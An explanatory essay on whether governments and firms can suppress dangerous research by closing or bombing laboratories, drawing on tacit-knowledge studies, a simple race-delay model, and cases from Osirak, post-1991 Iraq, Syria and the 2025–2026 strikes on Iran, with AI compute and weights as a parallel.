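# Suppressing dangerous research by closing laboratories: whether governments and technology firms can do it

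## What a laboratory holds and what it means to suppress a capability

In research policy, suppressing a dangerous capability means acting to stop people from developing or using it. A dangerous capability is the ability to do something that could cause great harm, such as making a nuclear weapon or automating cyberattacks. A government can bomb a laboratory, order it shut, classify its results or deny its staff the equipment they need. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Companies sometimes suppress their own work by declining to release it.

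Much of the research that governments want to suppress is dual-use, which means that its results can be used for both good and harm. The physics that helps an engineer design a power reactor also helps a bomb designer. Several groups therefore tend to have respectable reasons for pursuing the same result, and a government can rarely reach all of them. If it destroys or closes one laboratory and another group succeeds, the closure has only delayed the capability. The length of the delay depends on what the closed laboratory had that its rivals lack, how many rivals there are, and how close they are to succeeding.

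### What a closure removes

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal, Dennis gives an admittedly incomplete list of what a country needs to build a nuclear weapon: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site, and institutions able to manage a very large construction project. Leaving aside the money and the institutions, a laboratory holds equipment and materials, people, written results, and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and never fully write down.

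Different kinds of closure affect different items on that list. A bomb wrecks equipment and materials and may kill some of the staff. A closure order locks the building but leaves skilled staff looking for work. Neither does much about written results once copies exist elsewhere. Secrecy can contain those results, but only if it is imposed before publication. Staff take their tacit knowledge with them when they leave, though it fades if they have nothing to practise on.

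At an AI company, the equipment is mostly compute, the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. The people are researchers and engineers, and the written results are code and published methods. The company also has model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which have no good counterpart in a nuclear laboratory. Developers produce the weights by training, in which a program feeds the model vast amounts of data and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Running a trained model means applying the finished weights to a new input. One copy needs only a tiny fraction of the hardware used in training, although serving millions of customers still takes data centres full of chips.

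The effect of a closure depends heavily on its timing. If a data centre is destroyed during a training run, the developer has to resume from the last saved copy of the weights, and can't continue unless a comparable cluster is free. Destroying it after training achieves far less if another copy of the weights exists, because whoever holds that copy can run the model on suitable hardware without knowing how to train one. If the developer has let anyone download the weights (an open-weight model), closing the developer does not remove the copies people already have. A stolen weights file, unlike a stolen warhead, lets the thief run as many copies of the model as the available chips allow. To build a better successor, the thief still needs training compute and people who know how to use it.

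### Tacit knowledge and "uninventing" the bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) disputed the common view that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. They distinguished tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge, in the definition that Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* repeats, is knowledge that people can put into "words or symbols" and so pass on in documents or computer files. Their example of tacit knowledge, in a newspaper summary titled *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, was riding a bicycle, which most people can do but very few could explain exactly.

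They argue that textbook physics will outlast any disarmament treaty, but skill lasts only while people practise it and teach it to newcomers. If all design and production of nuclear weapons stopped for long enough (they suggest two generations), nobody with hands-on experience would remain, and later designers would have to reinvent the weapon even if they had the old diagrams.

Some of their best evidence is that physicists in 1942 badly underestimated the work of building a bomb. As MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the article, Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of bomb design. The first plan for his laboratory at Los Alamos provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part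 of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site. Much of the rest came from tasks that the physicists had expected to handle by obtaining existing equipment, but that turned out to require research. For example, they had expected the military to supply a gun that would fire one piece of uranium into another, but no existing gun fired fast enough at the size and weight a bomber could carry, so Los Alamos designed most of it.

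Copying was also slow. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Stalin gave top priority to reproducing it, but according to Mackenzie and Spinardi this took Soviet designers four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original. The comparison is limited because the Soviet Union also had to produce the plutonium, in a country wrecked by war, and nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. Iraq provides better evidence about design. It bought vacuum furnaces, a press suited to making explosive lenses, high-speed cameras and weapons-related computer programs, but by 1991 it still had no settled, practical design.

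The authors also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, and the designers among them insisted that computer models could not replace judgement. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to say this. But MacKenzie notes that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge.

The paper itself includes the main objection, which is that everyone knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible, and no closure can remove that knowledge. The Soviet government funded a modest research effort before August 1945, then made the bomb a top priority. Later programmes could also save years of work by concentrating on one material and one design, because the Americans had shown that both plutonium and uranium worked. Relevant skill also survives outside weapons laboratories, in the nuclear power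 industry and among specialists in shaped explosive charges. A group content with a crude device might need much less skill. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, once argued that someone with enough plutonium could build a neutron reflector out of steel kitchen mixing bowls. He later put his name to a more sceptical analysis, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has tried the idea.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of skill as only one part of irreversible disarmament, alongside dismantling the materials and institutions of a weapons complex and changing what the weapons mean to the states that hold them. All of this assumes that everyone stops. When one laboratory closes and four stay open, the skill stays in daily use at the four, and the dismissed staff may take more of it there. In that situation, the need for tacit knowledge slows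 down newcomers. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare it to friction, and add that a reinvention effort that takes years gives intelligence agencies years to notice it.

### Would someone else have found it?

The history of science is a reason to expect rivals to exist, even if tacit knowledge is a reason to expect them to be slow. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, often within a few years of one another. Newton and Leibniz both devised the calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both invented a telephone in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle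 multiples", including those with only one known discoverer (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

Two years later Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, added that the inevitability of a discovery depends on how many able scientists work on the problem. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many people of what ability it takes to make a solution likely within a given period. If the number falls far enough, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Merton meant this as a warning to funders who wanted to cut out "wasteful duplication". The same reasoning suggests that a government could prevent a discovery by reducing the number of groups working on it, provided that it can reduce the number far enough.

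A list of famous coincidences also doesn't show how often a discovery is made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that try to measure this, and their figures suggest that most research is not independently duplicated. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project, which implies a risk of roughly 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where a shared database records nearly every protein structure that researchers work out, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first suggest a rate of about 0.02%. If the chance that somebody else publishes a given idea stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years.

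Ideas attract more competition when people can see their importance in advance. The most sought-after group of proteins in the database drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median one. Clancy shows that if an idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, the probability that it goes unfound for twenty years drops to 12%. He doubts that the chance stays constant, since it may rise as the surrounding knowledge fills in or fall as the field moves on. People recognise the importance of bombs, ciphers and very profitable AI models beforehand, so suppression tends to target the research most likely to have rivals. Some laboratory may be the only one pursuing an idea that will prove enormously important, but a government would seldom know to close it.

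### The arithmetic of removing one group

In a simple model of the effect of closing a laboratory, five equally good groups work independently toward the same capability. Each has a constant chance of success per unit of time, with an average wait of five years, so its waiting time is exponentially distributed and it succeeds at a rate of one-fifth per year. Independent rates add, so the five together succeed at a rate of one per year, and the expected wait for the first success is one year. Closing one group lowers the combined rate to four-fifths per year and raises the expected wait to 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 years, a delay of three months.

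That three-month delay is an average of two different outcomes. There is a four-fifths chance that one of the surviving groups would have come first anyway, so the closure causes no delay. In the remaining one-fifth of cases, the closed group would have won, and it takes another 1.25 years on average for one of the others to succeed. The closure reduces the chance that somebody succeeds within the first year only from 63% to 55%.

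Closing more groups pays progressively better:

| Groups still working | Expected wait for the first success | Gained by the latest closure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 months | – |
| 4 | 15 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 20 months | 5 months |
| 2 | 30 months | 10 months |
| 1 | 60 months | 30 months |

Closing the last group would prevent the capability altogether, for as long as nobody started again.

In a race with a clear leader, destroying the leader's laboratory delays the result by the leader's margin. If one group will finish in a year and the next best in three, the delay is two years. Destroying any other laboratory gains nothing. In other races, every group depends on a bottleneck, an input that few can supply. Cutting it off stops all the groups once their stocks run out, until they find a substitute, build a new source or smuggle the input in. American controls on AI chips are an attempt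 to use such a bottleneck.

Several assumptions behind the three-month figure are doubtful. The assumption that the groups are equally able probably matters least. If one of the five groups works twice as fast as each of the others, closing it gains five months instead of three. The assumption of a constant chance of success is harder to accept, because it implies that a group in its fourth year is no nearer the goal than on its first day. That may suit a search for a lucky idea, but an engineering project accumulates progress. If five such projects are all due to finish within a few weeks of one another, closing one gains at most those few weeks.

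Closing one laboratory can speed up or slow down its rivals, so the model is wrong to treat them as independent. Staff from the closed laboratory can join rivals and speed up their work, but the rivals also lose whatever it used to publish. The model also treats the closure as permanent, although a group whose people and records survive can start again elsewhere. Its least safe assumption may be that the remaining laboratories do not react. They might take the closure as a warning and slow down, or as proof that the capability is real or that they need it for their own protection, and speed up. Soviet leaders sped up their atomic bomb work after Hiroshima, though they were reacting to a rival's success, not a closure.

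### When a threat or promise is credible

Governments and companies often try to get the effect of closing a laboratory without actually closing it, by threatening to close one or promising to close their own. Such a threat or promise is credible when whoever makes it can carry it out, would choose to do so when the time came, and can show others that both are true.

The ability to carry out a threat depends partly on reach. A government that threatens to destroy every laboratory of a certain kind has to find them all, and it cannot destroy model weights that are already on unknown computers. The will to carry out a threat depends on what whoever made it would gain and lose at the moment of acting. If a strike would risk war for an average gain of three months, the target can reasonably expect it never to come. The same threat is easier to believe against a front-runner with a two-year lead,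 or against the only factory that makes some essential part.

The target has to know what would provoke the strike and believe that a laboratory that complies will be safe, since staff who expect to be bombed either way have good reason to hurry or move underground. If the target promises to stop, outsiders need verification, meaning some way to check by inspection, monitoring or intelligence. Inspectors can confirm that a reactor is in ruins much more easily than they can confirm that a company has deleted its last copy of a file.

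The problem of will is especially acute for a company that promises to halt its own research. If it stops alone in a five-way race, it delays the capability by three months on average and gives up its one-in-five chance of developing it first. A promise to stop if the other four do would achieve far more, but each company would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

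## Iraq, 1981–2003: a bombed reactor and a programme dismantled under inspection

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed an unfinished nuclear reactor outside Baghdad in less than two minutes. Ten years later, United Nations inspectors began to dismantle the secret nuclear programme that Iraq had built since the raid. Iraq had the same government and some of the same scientists both times, so bombing a programme and dismantling it can be compared unusually closely here. The comparison is uneven, though, because the inspectors arrived after Iraq had lost a war and while it was under sanctions.

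### What Israel destroyed

France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq a research reactor, which the French called Osirak and the Iraqis Tammuz. Iraq had wanted a gas-graphite reactor, which could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, writes that France supplied a less suitable model. A reactor makes plutonium when spare neutrons from its fuel strike ordinary uranium, and this one, whose core sat in a pool of plain water, had few to spare. Iraq's leaders nevertheless wanted a weapon, and in September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

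Before sending aircraft in 1981, Israel tried and failed to persuade France and the United States to stop the project, and in 1979 it bombed the reactor core while the core awaited shipment in a French port (Fields, 2025, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*). Iranian jets attacked the site in September 1980, early in the Iran–Iraq War, but hit only secondary buildings. The Israeli raid in 1981 killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

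Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made differ enormously. Reiter collects several and notes that even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kg of plutonium.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the strike | 25 kg | 10 weeks |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
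| The CIA, in 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more sceptical and thought that producing one bomb's worth of plutonium would most likely take 10 to 30 years. The CIA accepted that Iraq could produce 10 kg a year by surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium, but doubted that it could do this without the French or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) noticing.

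Inspectors from the IAEA, the UN body that checks whether countries divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, would have visited Osirak every two to four weeks, and French technicians were there all the time. Reiter reports that producing enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. It would also have used more fuel than research required, and France supplied the fuel. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, conceded in CNN's *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003) that "it was difficult for us to cheat using that reactor."

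Critics of the safeguards, including the former IAEA official Roger Richter, replied that Iraq could work between visits or invent reasons to keep inspectors out. Iraq did keep them out for a few months after the Iranian raid of 1980, although some French technicians stayed and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. A harder objection to answer is that Iraq had agreed to admit the French technicians only until 1989. After that, the main restraint would have been France's control of the fuel.

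The fuel was also dangerous because the roughly 12 kg of uranium that France shipped in 1980 was enriched to 93%, which is weapons grade. It stayed in Iraq under IAEA supervision after the Israeli bombing. For later shipments, France wanted to switch to fuel enriched to only 7%, which could run the reactor but could not serve as the core of a bomb.

### What Iraq did next

Saddam responded by calling on Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had jailed in 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Jafar was released within months of the raid. Reiter dates his return to work to September 1981, while Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the ruined reactor in 1982, dates his release to early July in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*. Saddam told Jafar that Iraq needed a deterrent against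 Israel and would build a weapon in secret.

Jafar advised Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. IAEA inspectors could then keep confirming that Osirak was a wreck while the weapons work went on at sites they didn't visit. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants, and to fit walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the structure easy to repair.

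The new programme aimed at uranium rather than plutonium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb needs uranium that is around 90% U-235. In 1981, according to Fanack, Iraqi scientists chose electromagnetic separation, an American method from the 1940s that uses magnets to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Later they concentrated on gas centrifuges, which do the same job by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and bought much of the technology in West Germany. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, judged that losing the reactor in the raid and failing to replace it had "compelled" Iraq to pursue secret enrichment by the mid-1980s, in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005).

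Accounts of the raid often cite a jump from 400 staff and $400 million to 7,000 staff and $10 billion. Reiter takes these figures from Hamza's CNN interview and Jafar's memoirs. In the interview, Hamza spoke of $400 million already "invested" by 1981 and of a later "$10 billion investment", so he seems to have been comparing total spending at two dates, not annual budgets. He did not say when the staff reached 7,000. His reliability is also disputed. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who had overseen the weapons programmes, called him a "professional liar", and the former inspector David Albright, who had once written an article with him, concluded that he exaggerated his experiences in Iraq. The programme certainly grew a great deal, but these figures are weak evidence of exactly how much.

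By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected them to be ready in 1993 or 1994, by which time Iraq would have had enough uranium for one bomb. Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three a year by 1997.

### Did the strike gain time?

Israel said the raid had set Iraq back by at least a decade, and former prime minister Ehud Barak later put the delay at up to 15 years. Tamsett wrote that without Osirak, Iraq had to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which posed technical problems it never overcame, and that its lack of a bomb by 1991 proves the strike worked. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, made the weaker claim that the raid only set Saddam back, but that this kept him from having a bomb when the Gulf War came, and he never got another chance afterwards. On this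 account, a short delay became permanent because Iraq invaded Kuwait, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981.

Reiter denies that the strike gained even that much. He argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, that inspectors would have caught any serious attempt, and that France would then have cut off the fuel. US documents released forty years after the raid support part of his argument. According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), they strongly suggest that the Europeans building Osirak had already contained Iraq's ambitions.

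The political scientist Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and reached a more mixed verdict. The raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, as Tamsett says, but it also set off a secret weapons programme "that did not previously exist". After a decade of gross inefficiency, that programme was close to producing a weapon.

Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter disagree about what kind of weapons programme the raid could have delayed. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, but he takes this from Hamza's memoir. The Iraqi scientists whose interviews Braut-Hegghammer used described something much vaguer, and Fields quotes her description of the effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized". She adds in her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that Iraq meant to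 use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it ever obtained a better reactor outside inspection, not to make plutonium for a bomb. If she is right, Israel destroyed a training facility but left most of the people training there alive.

What the strike achieved depends on what Iraq would have done in the 1980s without it. Iraq might have tried to make plutonium at Osirak and been caught, in which case the strike gained nothing. If it had hidden the work, it would still have needed a practical bomb design, which its scientists lacked even in 1991, when they had far more money and colleagues than in 1981. They had not yet mastered the explosive lenses that compress the core or the device that starts the chain reaction. If a design had been ready in 1992, with plutonium waiting, the strike would have gained a year or two, because Jafar expected enough uranium for one bomb in 1993 or 1994. That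 figure is only illustrative, and a defender of the strike could fairly answer that a government with plutonium in hand would have put its designers to work sooner.

Reiter's argument deals less well with another possibility, that Iraq would have built secret plants even without the raid, if only because it was at war with Iran until 1988. He relies on IAEA safeguards to stop cheating at Osirak, but the agency's inspectors checked the sites that Iraq declared and failed to find the enrichment programme it ran elsewhere during the 1980s. Reiter replies that the raid led to a secret programme anyway, and probably sooner. That seems likely, though the war makes it hard to say how much sooner. Fields describes progress between 1981 and 1987 as fitful, and in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons*, Braut-Hegghammer notes that the bomb was not Saddam's main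 priority even after the attack.

The claim that the raid delayed Iraq by a decade is therefore weak, because Iraq's own design problems would probably have kept it from a bomb for most of the ten years between the raid and the Gulf War anyway. The evidence that the strike strengthened Iraq's determination is better, since several Iraqi scientists independently describe the change. But the strike also had one lasting effect in Israel's favour. France never rebuilt the reactor, though Saudi Arabia offered to help pay for it, and a secret replacement that Iraq began in 1985 got no further than theoretical studies.

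### Dismantling the programme after 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear facilities on a much larger scale. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the bombing heavily damaged some of them, but many bombs missed. Other sites escaped because Iraq had spent ten years hiding and dispersing its programme, and the Americans did not know where they were or that they existed.

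The war's settlement accomplished more. As a condition of the ceasefire, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under international supervision, and kept sanctions on the country in the meantime. An IAEA action team handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission, handled most of the rest. The inspectors could demand access to places Iraq had not declared and destroy what they found, powers the IAEA had lacked in the 1980s.

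The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that the action team uncovered and dismantled most of the programme, including a crash effort to make a single bomb from enriched reactor fuel, begun after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The inspectors had that fuel, the most immediately dangerous material Iraq had, shipped out of the country. The fuel had survived the bombing of both 1981 and 1991.

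The biological programme took longer to expose. Its main factory, Al Hakam, lay in the desert south-west of Baghdad, and coalition aircraft never attacked it because nobody had identified it. Iraq told inspectors that the factory made animal feed. By 1995 the inspectors had traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than Iraqi hospitals could use, and in July of that year Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. Kamal defected to Jordan the following month, which led the government to hand over a large store of documents and admit that it had loaded the agents into weapons. In 1996 the Special Commission supervised the demolition of Al Hakam.

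Inspectors could also come back, which made it harder to rebuild what they had destroyed. They fitted cameras, tagged equipment, questioned staff and compared import records with what they saw. But they had no control over the staff themselves. Albright noted in a 2002 history on exportcontrols.info that Iraq had apparently kept its technical teams together, and many outsiders suspected that it did so to restart the programme.

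Inspectors left Iraq in late 1998, shortly before American and British forces bombed the country again. For four years nobody could say with confidence what Iraq was doing, and in March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, claiming that it had kept or revived its weapons. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group's search of the country after the invasion, told the US Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war, as Kerr reports in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. The group judged that Iraq had done no work on nuclear weapons design since 1991 and that its ability to restart had steadily decayed, as MacKenzie and Spinardi's account of unpractised skill would predict.

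Inspection was only part of the reason Iraq disarmed. Iraq let the inspectors in because it had lost a war, and it obstructed them whenever it thought it could. Force helped to keep the inspections going. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for failing to comply with inspections, and Fuhrmann credits that strike with significantly curtailing Iraq's electromagnetic programme. Sanctions restricted Iraq's money and imports and gave Saddam a reason to cooperate. Duelfer found that Saddam wanted to get rid of the sanctions and then rebuild the weapons, and that he tried to preserve the necessary knowledge in the meantime (Washington Times, 2004). The Survey Group's findings therefore can't show how long the disarmament would have lasted once the sanctions were gone.

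Sanctions impoverished ordinary Iraqis for more than a decade, a far greater harm than the 1981 raid had caused. Inspectors could destroy the weapons they found, but after years of Iraqi lies they could not convince Washington that none were left. Iraq had given up its weapons and was invaded anyway, which gives other governments reason to doubt that complying will keep them safe.

### Sixteen attacks, and a reactor in Syria

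One country's history can't settle whether attacks work in general. According to Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, Braut-Hegghammer herself warned against using Iraq to predict the result elsewhere. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, collected sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They counted any use of force by a state against a facility connected with a weapons programme if the attacker meant to delay the target from acquiring a bomb. They then separated peacetime attacks from those made during a war between the two states, and examined whether each had delayed the programme.

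Kreps and Fuhrmann found that peacetime attacks caused only modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important targets were. Attacks worked best when the target state was still far from having a bomb, but Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that these are also the hardest to justify under international law, since no threat is imminent.

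Sixteen attacks is a small sample, and the attacks were not independent of one another. In Fuhrmann's survey, the attacks on countries without nuclear weapons targeted only four programmes, those of Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Several were repeated attempts on one site, such as the heavy-water plant in occupied Norway on which the German programme depended. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on that plant in November 1943 and set production back by a few months.

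The results are also hard to interpret because governments choose their targets. Fuhrmann explains that states mostly attack the programmes of authoritarian rivals they have already fought, and are more likely to strike when they expect to succeed. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility whose loss would hold up everything else, so an average over such cases probably exaggerates what bombing would do to a programme with many sites. A country attacked when it is far from a bomb might never have built one, yet its failure looks like the attacker's success. There may also be a bias in the other direction. If attackers pick the most determined governments, those are the most likely to carry on afterwards, and observers may blame the strike for determination that was already there. Kreps and Fuhrmann studied only attacks, with no untouched programmes for comparison, so they had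 to judge case by case what would have happened otherwise. Their finding of a modest delay is reasonable evidence about the kind of programme that states have chosen to bomb, but much weaker evidence about other kinds.

Syria is the most favourable case for bombing. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. The reactor had not yet started up. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request for the United States to bomb it. He thought the mission would be easy but feared "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. The raid drew very little blowback. Few leaders condemned it, and Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning what had stood there. Israel did not publicly admit responsibility until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian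 government to avoid retaliating.

Syria is not known to have tried again. It had relied on a foreign supplier and, as far as outsiders know, had no second route to a bomb and no large group of experienced weapons scientists. Its government also had less and less opportunity after civil war broke out in 2011 and Islamic State later seized the area around the site. Nobody can therefore tell how long the raid alone would have stopped Syria. In hindsight, the war makes the raid look more valuable, because Islamic State might have captured a working reactor there.

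After 1981 Israel made it a policy to stop hostile neighbours from acquiring nuclear weapons, and it acted on that policy 26 years later by bombing Syria's reactor at al-Kibar. The threat was credible, but neither Iraq nor Syria gave up in response. Iraq hid and dispersed its plants, and Syria concealed its reactor, with less success. In the Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a strike is most likely to discourage a country at Syria's stage, which has little to rebuild and may struggle to find another supplier. A country that has already mastered producing nuclear fuel can replace its losses more quickly and has more reason to want a deterrent. She had Iran in mind, where Fuhrmann counted six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy.

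## Iran, 2025–2026: strikes on a programme spread over many sites

By June 2025 Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA, whereas Iraq had only one reactor worth bombing in 1981. Iran also knew how to enrich uranium and made its own centrifuges. Israel bombed the programme from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Both attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that was still not settled in October. IAEA inspectors have not entered any of the bombed plants since June 2025, so outsiders have to judge the results from satellite pictures, intelligence and figures from before the first attack.

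### The programme before the strikes

Iran enriched uranium at a large underground plant and a smaller pilot plant at Natanz, and at a third plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Together the three plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 cascades, groups of machines that pass slightly richer gas from one stage to the next.

Iran's largest enrichment plant, at Natanz, was less dangerous than the smaller one at Fordow. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a quarterly report issued two weeks before the strikes, the large Natanz plant enriched uranium only to 5%, which suits power reactors. Fordow made about nine-tenths of the uranium enriched to 60%, and used no more than 350 advanced centrifuges for the last step. In December 2024 Iran began feeding those centrifuges uranium already enriched to 20%, which raised Fordow's output of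 60% material to over 34 kg a month. Iran's stock of 60% material reached 408.6 kg on 17 May 2025, up 133.8 kg since February (DW, 2025), and the IAEA estimated it at 440.9 kg on 13 June.

Inspectors knew much more about the uranium than about the centrifuges. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran had let them monitor its centrifuge workshops as well as its enrichment plants. The United States withdrew in 2018, Iran dropped its own commitments in stages from 2019, and in February 2021 it ended the extra monitoring. In June 2022 it had the IAEA's surveillance equipment removed. The agency concluded that it had permanently lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made. But inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and measured the enriched uranium they produced. They were at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and at the Natanz pilot plant the next day.

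On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to examine it on 13 June but cancelled the visit when Israel's attack began that day.

### Why the stockpile matters more than the buildings

Enriching uranium raises its share of U-235 by removing atoms of U-238, which makes up nearly all the rest and cannot sustain a chain reaction. Most of the U-238 goes in the early stages:

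| Enrichment | U-238 atoms left for every seven of U-235 | Iran's stock as gas, 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 993 | – |
| 5% | 133 | 6,024.4 kg |
| 20% | 28 | 184.1 kg |
| 60% | 5 | 440.9 kg |
| 90% (weapons grade) | fewer than 1 | none known |

Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 993 are U-238. A plant has to remove 988 of these to reach 60% U-235, and only about four more to reach 90%. Real plants also lose some U-235 in their waste, which specialists allow for with a measure of effort called separative work. By that measure, too, uranium at 60% is about 99% of the way to weapons grade.

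A country with such a stock therefore needs few centrifuges to enrich it to weapons grade. A rough calculation from Fordow's output in spring 2025 suggests that the same 350 centrifuges could have done this for all 440.9 kg in about four months, ignoring breakdowns and set-up time. They were less than 2% of Iran's centrifuges, and losing the rest would stop Iran from building up a large new stock but not from further enriching the one it had. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that this stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs, according to the Associated Press's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). The stock is also much easier to hide than a plant. It weighs about 650 kg as uranium hexafluoride, the form that centrifuges use, and one lorry could carry it.

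Buildings still matter for the steps after enrichment. A bomb needs uranium metal, and the strikes damaged the part of a plant at Isfahan where Iran had installed equipment to make it. In May 2025, inspectors had found that equipment ready but unused. Iran would also need a working bomb design and people who could build from it.

### What the attacks destroyed

According to the September edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the attacks destroyed the above-ground part of the Natanz pilot plant and extensively damaged its underground halls, which showed signs of direct hits. Grossi expected that Fordow had suffered "very significant damage". Bombs also hit four plants at Isfahan that converted uranium or made fuel from it, an unfinished reactor at Khondab, and workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan that made centrifuges or their parts.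 The damage to the workshops may matter more in the long run than the damage to the halls, because Iran can't refill a repaired hall without new centrifuges.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank founded by the former inspector David Albright, concluded that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges. It judged that this left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Nobody has been inside the plants to count the destroyed machines. The inference is reasonable for centrifuges that were running at the time, because they spin so fast that a shock or a sudden power cut can break them. It doesn't cover any machines that Iran kept elsewhere.

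The 2026 war did much less visible damage to nuclear sites. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, Grossi described damaged entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the working power reactor at Bushehr. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026) pointed out that the agency had made no major changes to its assessment of the programme after three months of a war whose stated aim was to keep Iran from building a bomb.

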